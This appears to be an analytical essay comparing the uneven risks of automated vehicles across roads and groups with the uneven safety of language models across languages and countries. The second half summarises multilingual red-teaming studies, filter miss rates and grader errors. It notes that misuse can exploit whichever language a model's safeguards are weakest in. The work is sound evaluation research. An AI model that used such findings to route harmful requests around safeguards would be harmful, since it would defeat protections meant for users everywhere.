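A stricter approach is to forbid any increase in risk for particular groups. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by 14 independent experts appointed by the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. The categories include pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers. The rule applies to each new model or software update, and benefits such as less congestion can't make up for an increase in physical harm.

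The German commission came close to this position when it discussed how to program cars for unavoidable crashes. It forbade "offsetting" victims, such as sacrificing one person to save several. But it thought software designed to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody can tell which few people it will harm.

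The passage is about crash software. If we extend it to the decision to deploy a whole system, its reasoning supports the invented system when everyone rides the same mix of roads, and counts against that system when the residents bear the danger. But the words "in equal measure" are probably too strict, because taken literally they would rule out a system that made everyone safer while helping some people more than others.

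The European rule has the opposite weakness, because its categories are too broad to protect the residents. If all the victims in the example are passengers, passenger deaths fall from 10 to 3.98 per billion miles, so the system passes even though the residents' risk has risen twentyfold.

The rule is also hard to enforce with crash statistics. If a group accounts for 2% of road deaths, a new software version would have to drive 15 billion miles without killing anyone in that group to show with 95% confidence that it was no more dangerous to them than human drivers. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that conclusive figures may take decades. They recommend tracking near-collisions and specific functions, such as how reliably the car recognises traffic lights.

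### Groups that critics choose afterwards

People who defend judging a system by its average safety reply that any change harms some group if critics divide the population finely enough. In the 1990s, for example, airbags saved many American drivers but killed some children in front seats. A strict ban on raising any group's risk would have kept airbags out of cars. Manufacturers and regulators later reduced the danger with less forceful airbags and advice to put children in the back seat.

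This is a good objection to rules that let critics choose the groups after seeing the results. It is weaker against rules about individuals, because critics can't split an individual into smaller groups. A person's yearly risk also includes every road they use, so it doesn't depend on how an evaluator classifies the roads.

Comparing individual complaints doesn't allow everyone who would be made worse off to block a system. Suppose the invented system caused 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles on flood-prone roads. The residents' yearly risk would rise by 1 in 100,000, while everyone else's would fall by 8 in 100,000. The other passengers would then have a stronger complaint against refusing the system than the residents would have against using it, so a contractualist who compares the risks people face beforehand would accept it.

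### When the existing distribution is unfair

Another reply is that risk is unjustly distributed today, so nobody has a right to keep a favourable share of it. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, points out that wealthier people already get more of the benefits of road transport, while worse-off people bear much of the risk. A rule that protects every group's present level of safety would also protect this advantage.

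Suppose half of all driving takes place in a rich suburb with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and half in a poor district with 3. A new system would bring the rate to 0.5 in both. A strict ban on risk transfer would forbid the system because it makes driving in the suburb five times as dangerous. The ban seems wrong in this case, because the system would cut total deaths by about two-thirds and give everyone the same risk.

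The same reasoning can count against a system that reduces deaths overall. If the people along the flood-prone roads are poorer than average, the invented system makes an existing injustice worse. Berkey wants fairness as well as fewer deaths. He expects richer people to own most automated cars at first, so cars that always prioritize their own occupants would shift danger onto poorer people in ordinary cars.

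In one of Berkey's examples, an automated car meets a bus in its lane on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, there is about a 90% chance that the bus will go over the edge with 31 people on board. If it drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying. Hitting the wall is fairer and results in fewer expected deaths, but a company that wants to please its customers may program the car to stay in its lane.

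Bonnefon and colleagues try to correct old inequalities without making anyone less safe. Besides protecting each category, they suggest that regulators may require cars to drive more carefully around people, such as cyclists, who suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road. This works as long as the new technology brings a large enough safety gain to share, but not in the rich suburb, where any fair distribution makes somebody less safe.

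### Choosing without knowing where one will live

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that an impartial choice is the one a person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the example, such a person would have a 1% chance of being a resident, but their overall risk of death with the system would be less than half their risk with human drivers. Someone who cared only about staying alive would choose the system.

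This is probably the best defence of adding up deaths, because it starts from what each individual would want. But the residents know where they live. They never made Harsanyi's choice, and it is unclear why they should be bound by what they would have chosen in ignorance. The philosopher John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment to design a just society, denied that people in this position should assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they should give particular attention to how the worst-off would fare.

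Harsanyi's argument is more convincing when people really don't know whether they will face the extra risk. If people moved house often, most would spend only part of their lives near a flood-prone road. Over 75 years of riding, a person could live near one for up to three years and still be safer overall with the system than with human drivers.

### A ceiling on each person's risk

Regulators of hazardous industries faced the same conflict before robotaxis existed. In 1986, a public inquiry report on Sizewell B, a planned British nuclear power station, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk. HSE did so, and later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* quotes HSE's principle that good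 regulation has to address both the risk to individuals and wider concerns in society.

The consultancy Risktec gives the limits on one person's yearly risk of death that hazardous industries now generally use:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE first chose 1 in 1,000 because high-risk groups already faced roughly that risk. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, the operator has to reduce a risk above the highest tolerable level almost regardless of cost. If the risk is between the two levels, the operator has to make it as low as reasonably practicable.

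The regulator also looks at harm to groups, since a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people face it. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 means one death a century in a village of 100 people, but 100 deaths a year in a city of a million. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* explains that a group measure shows the overall risk to a population, while only an individual measure shows how evenly people share it.

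Under HSE's main figure for group risk, an accident that kills 50 or more people at once is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, note that HSE defines clear boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance on group risk. A limit on disasters would hardly affect robotaxis, whose fatal crashes would usually kill one or two people. Pressure to lower the total number of such deaths comes mainly from the duty to keep reducing risk wherever reasonably practicable.

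HSE wrote these limits for industrial hazards, but we can also apply them to the invented system. If everyone rides the same mix of roads, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 25,000, which is within the limit for the public. If the residents do all the flood-prone riding, their yearly risk is 1 in 500, which is 20 times the limit for the public and twice the limit for workers.

The table shows the highest death rate on the flood-prone roads that each rule allowed, in deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers on those roads is 1.

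| Rule | Residents do all the riding there | Everyone does 1% of their riding there |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths must fall | 80 | 80 |
| Nobody may lose more than others gain individually | 1.8 | 80 |
| Nobody's risk may rise | 1 | 80 |
| Nobody's yearly risk may exceed 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 80 |

The four rules give different answers only when the same people keep bearing the risk, rather than everyone sharing it equally. The last two rules happen to give the same answer in this example because passengers already face a yearly risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 with human drivers.

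A ceiling doesn't protect everyone whose risk rises. Someone whose yearly risk rose from 1 in a million to 90 in a million would still be below it. Below the ceiling, British practice allows some trading of risk between people. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a factory that replaces a large tank of a dangerous substance with drums. The neighbours become safer, but the workers who change the drums face more danger. The operator has to weigh the added risk to those workers against the benefit to the neighbours.

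Enforcing the ceiling can also lead to more deaths overall. If the operator can't repair the system, keeping the residents' risk from rising to 1 in 500 means about six more deaths per billion miles. That seems defensible when the system would save about four lives for each one lost, but it would be much harder to defend if the system would save a thousand for each one lost.

### What people accept in surveys

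Most people seem willing to add up small risks. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how automated cars should distribute risk in everyday traffic. In every country, the vast majority considered how severe a crash would be as well as how likely it was. The answers were very similar across cultures, and people in no country gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify.

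In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 1,807 people in Germany positioned an automated car between two other vehicles. A collision with either was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the middle position gave the lowest chance of a crash. On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves as the car's passenger and the move increased their own risk.

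These participants accepted more danger for one person to protect several. But the extra risk was tiny, lasted for a single encounter and could fall on anyone. The residents of the flood-prone roads face a large risk every day, and people who accept the first trade might well reject the second.

Surveys about certain death are less consistent. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) describes a 2016 study in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but were much less willing to buy one. Krügel and Uhl found that this conflict disappeared when they asked about everyday risks. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that gathered almost 40 million judgements, people strongly preferred saving more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones. The German commission prohibits any distinction by age in unavoidable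 crashes, so a regulator can't follow both the commission and the survey's preference for younger people.

Some philosophers doubt that such surveys should guide policy. Krügel reports their objections that participants have little experience of automated cars, that preferences can be prejudiced, and that a survey collects choices without testing the reasons for them. These are good grounds for not letting a majority decide how much danger a minority must bear. Surveys are still useful for predicting a backlash. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study in which people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe. The invented system is two and a half times as safe overall, so many people might reject it even if everyone shared the danger equally.

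## Language models across languages and countries

Users of language models can face concentrated risk too. Call an answer unsafe if it helps someone do harm, or would hurt a person who followed it. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers in 0.5% of conversations in most languages. In one language, which accounts for 0.5% of all conversations, the rate is 10%. The average is

0.995 × 0.5% + 0.005 × 10% = 0.4975% + 0.05% ≈ 0.55%

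Speakers of that language get unsafe answers at 20 times the rate everyone else does, but the average is barely higher than it would be without them. They have 0.5% of the conversations and get 9% of the unsafe answers. If the developer cut the rate in all the other languages from 0.5% to 0.45%, the average would fall below 0.5%, even though nothing had changed for these speakers.

A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five in that language, and there is a 59% chance that none of those five would include an unsafe answer. But an evaluator who chose 29 conversations in that language would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe answer.

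Published tests usually measure the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. Few real conversations contain a harmful request, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean that 10% of conversations include an unsafe answer. The tests are still useful for comparing languages.

### The joint government test

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore, ran the broadest official test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models from 2024 whose weights are public. The institutes wrote over 6,000 translations of 699 English prompts, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get past safeguards. The translations were in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin,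 Swahili and Telugu. A third language model and people who knew the language both graded the answers, and the human grade counted when they disagreed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but their results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. They did worse in Mandarin and Japanese as well as Kiswahili, so the gap wasn't confined to *low-resource languages*, which have little text available for training.

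English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the highest-scoring language for one model and 14% below for the other. When Cantonese was compared with English, about as many answers were acceptable only in English as only in Cantonese. The models did worst on attempts to get past safeguards, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points.

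These results are only indicative, because the institutes analysed one run per language, most languages had few annotators, and some had only part of the prompts. Answers also had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so the rates reflect relevance as well as danger.

### Tests of other models

In September 2026, Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reported a much smaller test of Llama-3.1-8B, another open model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. When the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), with five to eight in each language.

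Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 770 tests if the rates were equal. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 375 prompts are 75 requests repeated in five languages and so are not independent. Even with zero failures in 75 English prompts, the true English failure rate could also be as high as about 4%, so the real gap could be as small as twofold.

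Some newer models show no gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores on 670 English prompts with their scores on a set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. The larger set includes the English prompts, which makes the gaps look a quarter smaller than they are, so the last column gives the average for the other three languages alone.

| Model (1 = safest) | English | All four languages | Other three languages |
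|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Safety differs far more between models than between languages. A Mistral Large user would gain much more safety by switching to Claude Opus 4.8 than by switching to English. But four languages are too few to show whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are equally safe in others, such as Hausa.

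A larger study found that the usual pattern can reverse. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 315 harmful requests to 61 model configurations in ten languages, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million answers. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English, including every version of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The count of 22 overstates how common the reversal is, because most of these configurations are the same few models run at different levels of randomness. The 22 probably represent only six or seven models.

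*RedVox* (2026), a test of models that respond to speech, found that 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in other languages. Open models accounted for most of the difference. The worst, Voxtral, gave unsafe answers 28% of the time in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its English rate. Both languages have ample training data, so an evaluator who checks only low-resource languages could miss such a gap.

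### Safety filters

Many companies use a second model, called a filter or guard, to block a language model's harmful answers before they reach the user. In November 2026, the company Astroware reported results for a filter that covers 17 languages. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found in *HaloGuard 2.0* that the filter missed 7.5% of harmful answers on average, but 22.2% in Hindi.

| Language or group | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
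|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% |

The test contained about 284 harmful answers in each language, so the filter missed about 63 in Hindi and 13 in English. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Hindi also had the most false alarms, so the filter protects Hindi speakers less and blocks more of their harmless answers. Hundreds of millions of people speak Hindi, so this problem affects a large market.

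The real gaps may be larger, because Astroware tested its own product and used the filter's failures on this benchmark to generate some of the training data that corrected them.

A weak filter matters most when the model is also weak in the same language. Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests unsafely in English and 5% in Hindi. If this filter's errors are independent of the model's, users receive unsafe answers to 0.046% of harmful requests in English and 1.1% in Hindi. The rate is 24 times higher in Hindi, although the model and the filter are each only about five times worse.

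An evaluator therefore needs to test the model and the finished product separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also recommends this, because it is unclear how much of the known weakness outside English comes from models rather than filters.

### What developers publish

Developers describe their own tests in reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It gives one combined rate of harmless responses for all seven languages, which was 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where the model is given additional instructions.

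On claude.ai, 0.47% of responses in all languages combined were not harmless. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, these failures could be spread evenly, or they could all be in one language, which would then have a failure rate of 3.3%. For the model alone, the same extreme case would mean a failure rate of 37% in one language. Nothing suggests that the real rates are near these extremes, and Claude Opus 4.8's perfect scores in four languages are some evidence against them. But a Hindi speaker can't tell from the combined rate how safe the model is in Hindi.

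Two months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, advised developers to report results by language rather than as a single score. Its advice concerns tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but the reasoning applies equally to other harmful requests.

Anthropic tests Claude's knowledge in many more languages than its handling of harmful requests. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on exam questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. None of the seven languages in the harmful-request test is as poorly resourced as those three. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

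### Why safeguards weaken

The most common explanation for why models are less safe in some languages is a lack of training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found three recurring causes. Models are trained on little text in many languages, few native speakers have rated answers in those languages, and safety training in English carries over poorly to them.

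Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this carry-over inside small open models, using Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They first averaged a model's internal activations over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, u, is a direction that earlier research links to refusal. They repeated this in each African language to get a second direction, v, and calculated how much of the English direction v contains:

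retained share = (u · v) / (u · u)

The share is 100% if the two directions are identical and zero if they are unrelated. It was below 10% in eleven of twelve combinations of a language and a model, and 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama. With literal translations, it was negative in six of the twelve.

Oppong and colleagues measured internal signals, not how often the models gave unsafe answers, and a model might refuse a request in Twi through some other internal mechanism. The signal may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In Gaikwad's test of a Llama model of similar size, Swahili tied with Bengali for the most unsafe answers, although Swahili is the language in which Llama retained most of the English signal.

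Grok is least safe in English, which a lack of data can't explain. One plausible reason is that safety training makes most models safer in English than in other languages, so a model with little such training loses less safety in other languages. Zhang and colleagues found that the versions of Grok without step-by-step reasoning had the lowest overall safety of any models they tested, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

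Some failures concern one request in one language. To separate these from general weakness, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a model from educational testing, where statisticians distinguish a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty:

P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the language model's overall safety, and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds for every model, and τ is any extra difficulty of this request in this language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

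Suppose α is 1, δ is 0 and θ − β is 4. The chance of an unsafe answer in English is then 1.8%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it rises to 2.9%. For a request that also has τ = 2.5 in that language, the chance is 27%. A language's average can therefore look normal while a few requests in it are much more likely to get unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues found such requests most often in categories involving physical harm, such as theft and weapons.

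Adapting a model to a new language can also weaken its safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which further training on a new language had this effect even though the training material was harmless. A local company could do this by accident while trying to serve its community better.

### Poor translation and accidental safety

Most tests are translated from English, and a bad translation can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. It may turn a harmful request into nonsense, which any model will answer safely, or it may remove the words that a model would have recognised as dangerous. The Canadian team in the joint government test found that machine translation into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin and needed extensive correction.

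Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. But severe mistranslations caused some of the largest values of τ, so testers should have a native speaker read the most dangerous requests before reporting them.

Models can also seem safe because they are incompetent. Gaikwad included 25 requests about copyright but dropped them from the results, because Llama would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. *RedVox* found that 9.9% of answers from GPT-realtime2, the safest speech model in its test, were safe only because the model had misunderstood the request. This accidental safety will probably disappear as models learn the language.

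Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to two fixed answers, instead of asking it to write one. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) uses this method so that weak grammar doesn't count as a safety failure. But users receive written answers, and how dangerous those answers are may depend on details that the comparison leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok gave safer responses outside English because it didn't understand the prompts. Only 2.2% of its responses showed signs of this. After they corrected for it, Grok's English responses were still 6 to 9 points less safe than its responses in low-resource languages.

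### When the grader is wrong

Evaluators usually have another language model grade the answers, because most teams can't read thousands of answers in ten languages. In six of the ten languages in the joint government test, the automated grades differed from human grades on more than 5% of answers.

| Language | Disagreement between automated grader and people |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
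| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Disagreement was at or below 5% in four languages, including English and Kiswahili, so graders don't simply get worse with less training data. But in Japanese and Telugu, disagreement was at least as large as the gaps between languages that the institutes were trying to measure.

The automated grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named stranger's hair. The model explained how and advised consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it. Culture may contribute to such mistakes, since models tend to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would be impolite.

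Errors like these can hide a gap. Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe in English and 20% in another language. If the grader catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only half in the other language, the measured rates are 9.5% and 10%.

A grader that wrongly flags safe answers more often in some languages than in others can create a false safety gap between them. Gaikwad used a small automated grader and did not check its labels with native speakers. If it wrongly flagged 9% of safe answers outside English and none in English, that alone would produce about the result Gaikwad reports. An error rate of 9% is plausible, since Astroware's filter, which does a similar job, wrongly flags 12.8% of harmless answers in Hindi. Gaikwad's 35 unsafe answers are a good reason to investigate further, but weak evidence about the size of the gap.

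Some AI graders are better. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with two human graders on 300 answers and found 93% to 97% agreement on whether an answer was safe. However, native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the human graders relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages.

Even with a perfect grader, results would differ between languages by chance. If ten languages all had a true failure rate of 5% and an evaluator used 100 prompts in each, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts per language, the difference would typically be about 2 points. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) warns that chance inflates the gap in this way. Chance can also make one district look dangerous in a city where all districts are equally safe.

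### Harms that depend on the country

A sentence can be harmless in one country and dangerous in another, so evaluators sometimes test by *locale*, meaning a language together with the country or community where people use it.

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English probably wouldn't ask about those products, because English-speaking test writers wouldn't think of that danger. The user in such a case may have no harmful intent, so the case resembles the flood-prone road more closely than tests of harmful requests do.

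*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated prompts with versions that refer to real local people, places and customs. The local versions exposed failures in leading open models that the translations missed. Oppong and colleagues made similar pairs and found that local wording weakened the refusal signal in some combinations of language and model and strengthened it in others. Local prompts therefore aren't always harder for a model, but they cover dangers that translated prompts can't.

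Translated tests can also count a harmless answer as a failure. The joint government test included a request about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as an attempt to violate copyright, but the Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Tests can also pass a harmful answer about biology. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information that is low-risk in one country may help a criminal in a country that doesn't control access to dangerous materials.

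Dialects within a language raise similar problems. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. They also tested five moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, which widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages.

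Gaikwad argues that whether developers can find and fix local harms after release depends on who reports problems and in what language, since databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. The school buses in Austin had cameras, but schools in Atlanta relied on witnesses, and bad advice given to a Hausa speaker may likewise go unnoticed unless someone reports it.

### How far the gap has narrowed

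Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with 79% of unsafe requests in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. The rate was below 15% in high-resource languages.

Gaikwad's rate of 9.3% is far lower than the 79% Yong and colleagues found, and he attributes the fall to two more years of safety training. But he tested a different model with different requests. Yong and colleagues also counted a failure if GPT-4 complied in any one of several languages, so their rate for a single language was lower.

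The results of Zhang and colleagues give a better idea of how safe the large developers' models are. Averaged over ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, the GPT configurations they tested gave unsafe answers to between 4.2% and 6.6% of requests, and the Claude configurations to between 2.3% and 4.4%. A gap close to the one in 2023 would be hard to reconcile with averages that low. With a 6.6% average, the failure rate in any one language could be at most 66%, and only if the model never failed in the other nine.

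The gap has therefore probably narrowed a great deal in the best commercial models, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have probably nearly closed it in a few widely spoken languages. The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most safety tests cover between 10 and 20. Small open models and filters still show clear gaps, which matter because many local companies build their products on these models and filters.

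### Operating limits for a language model

Developers can limit the use of a language model, much as a robotaxi company limits its cars to an operational design domain. They can publish a list of supported languages, release a product only in some countries, or refer certain questions to a person.

A list of supported languages is a weak limit unless something enforces it. One of the two models in the joint government test officially supported only English but still answered in the other languages. For a vehicle, this would be called operating outside its design domain. In Telugu, one model answered a question about somebody's parents with invented facts, partly in English, including an irrelevant passage about the actress Reese Witherspoon.

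Enforcing the limit requires detecting the language, which is hard because many people mix two languages in one sentence or write Hindi in Latin letters. The models also sometimes confused Malay and Cantonese with similar languages. A regional release is easier to enforce but a poor substitute, because people in one country speak many languages, often shared with other countries.

Language models also have something like a car's fallback manoeuvre. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* says that when a safeguard flags a question about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model often answers instead. This fallback works only if the system detects the danger, as with the cars that didn't recognise construction zones. A filter that misses 22% of harmful answers in Hindi would not trigger it for those answers.

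Referral to a person has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the person can read the language and knows the country. A crisis line in another country may be no help at all. A Waymo drove past a school bus because a remote worker misjudged what was in front of the car, and a reviewer who depends on machine translation could easily make the same kind of mistake.

The consequences of exclusion also differ. A passenger whose robotaxi won't use a flood-prone road can usually find a human driver, but someone whose language a chatbot doesn't support may have no comparable alternative. In the invented example, blocking the language would prevent 500 unsafe answers per million conversations but also withhold 4,500 safe ones from the same speakers. Whether they end up safer depends on what they use instead, which might be a doctor, a rumour or an open model with no filter.

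A narrower limit may withhold fewer safe answers for each unsafe answer it prevents. Suppose medical questions account for 10% of conversations in that language and half of the unsafe answers. Blocking only those questions would prevent 250 unsafe answers and withhold 250 safe ones. This is like keeping cars off fast roads only when they flood, while still allowing them on dry fast roads and wet slower streets.

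Developers can also keep the service running and repair the weak part. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than a multilingual filter in most low-resource languages. In another study, training on 40,000 carefully selected Hindi examples worked as well as or better than training on 200,000 unselected ones. Such repairs are probably practical for most widely spoken languages, but for languages with few speakers, developers may not even find the native speakers needed to check the results.

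### Where the comparison with driving fails

Nobody gains by seeking out a flooded road, because it endangers the people on it, so a driving system's average risk depends on where people happen to travel. Similarly, when a language model's harm falls on the user, as with the toxic products in Hausa, the average risk depends on where and in what language people happen to use the model.

Misuse is different because a person who wants harmful help can choose any language in which the model will answer. The share of ordinary conversations in each language then stops mattering, and the relevant figure is closer to worst-group risk, the highest rate in any language:

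risk to users = Σ wₑrₑ, but risk from misuse ≈ the maximum of rₑ

In the invented example, the first figure is 0.55% and the second is 10%. Making the model perfectly safe in every other language would reduce the first to 0.05% and leave the second unchanged. A weak safeguard in one locale is a danger to people everywhere, because the victims of misuse may not speak the language or use the model at all.

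This gives developers a selfish reason to protect speakers of small languages, since the same fix protects everybody. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing for deliberate misuse in more languages than for ordinary use. But developers also become more tempted to exclude those speakers, because blocking the language would cut the risk from misuse from 10% to 0.5%, and nearly all of the harm from blocking it would fall on the speakers who lost the service.

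The formula overstates the danger where a model is too incompetent to be useful. The joint government test found more invented or meaningless answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and a garbled answer is little help to a criminal. If 10% of harmful requests succeed in one language but only 20% of the answers are usable, the effective rate is 2%. If 3% succeed in another language and 90% of the answers are usable, the effective rate is higher, at 2.7%. An evaluator looking for the weakest locale should measure how much an answer would help as well as whether the model refused. But incompetence is unlikely to provide much protection for long, now that a model can average 94% on exam questions in 42 languages.

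## Rules for deciding whether a system may be deployed

A regulator who knows the risk on every road, or in every language, still needs a rule for deciding whether to allow deployment. Reasonable rules lead to opposite decisions about the hypothetical driving system, even when everyone agrees on its death rates.

### Four rules applied to the invented system

We assume in the table that human drivers take over wherever the regulator bars the system, and that they cause 1 death per 100 million miles on every road. CVaR is again the average over the worst 5% of miles.

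| Approval rule | Figure to compare with 1 | Result | Deaths per billion miles afterwards | Whom it protects | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average below the human rate | 0.398 | Pass | 3.98 | The public as a whole | About 1.3 billion miles of ordinary service |
| CVaR below the human rate | 4.16 | Fail | 10 | Any group with at least 5% of the miles | Death rates and mileage for each environment |
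| Every environment below the human rate | 20 | Fail | 10 | Everyone in a listed environment | 300 million miles without a death in each environment |
| Average below the human rate, with failing environments left out | 0.208 | Pass | 2.08 | The public, and people on the roads left out | 300 million miles without a death on the remaining roads, and a way to recognise the others |

Approving the system because it is safer on average means accepting the extra deaths on flood-prone roads. Rejecting it results in about six more deaths per billion miles than using it everywhere, and about eight more than using it only on ordinary roads. Excluding flood-prone roads therefore results in the fewest deaths, but the people who live along them get a worse service.

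Requiring proof of safety in every environment can block a system that is safe in all of them. Suppose a system causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fifth of the human rate, in each of ten environments. If the regulator requires 300 million miles without a death in each, the system has a 55% chance of passing in any one environment but only about a 1 in 400 chance of passing in all ten.

Exclusion needs less data, because nobody has to prove anything about a road the cars don't use. It also settles what to do about environments with no data, because a company must test a road and show that it is safe before using it. If a regulator can restrict a system only after somebody has shown that a road is dangerous, a company may do better by not testing there.

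Exclusion is therefore a good default, but it doesn't work for hazards that a car can't route around, such as a stopped school bus. In those cases the regulator has to weigh average safety against the local danger, and perhaps cap each person's yearly risk.

### The British draft principles

Britain is writing rules that combine several of these ideas. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, which the government put out for consultation on June 17, 2026. The Act sets two aims for the principles: self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer with these vehicles than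 without them.

The invented system meets the second aim because it reduces total deaths. Principle 6 is a bigger obstacle because under it, vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

The word "disproportionate" could allow some increase in risk. Elsewhere in the consultation, the Department for Transport takes the stricter view that overall improvement should not make any group less safe. If the invented system caused 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles on flood-prone roads, 10% more than human drivers, the stricter version would rule it out, but the draft wording might allow it.

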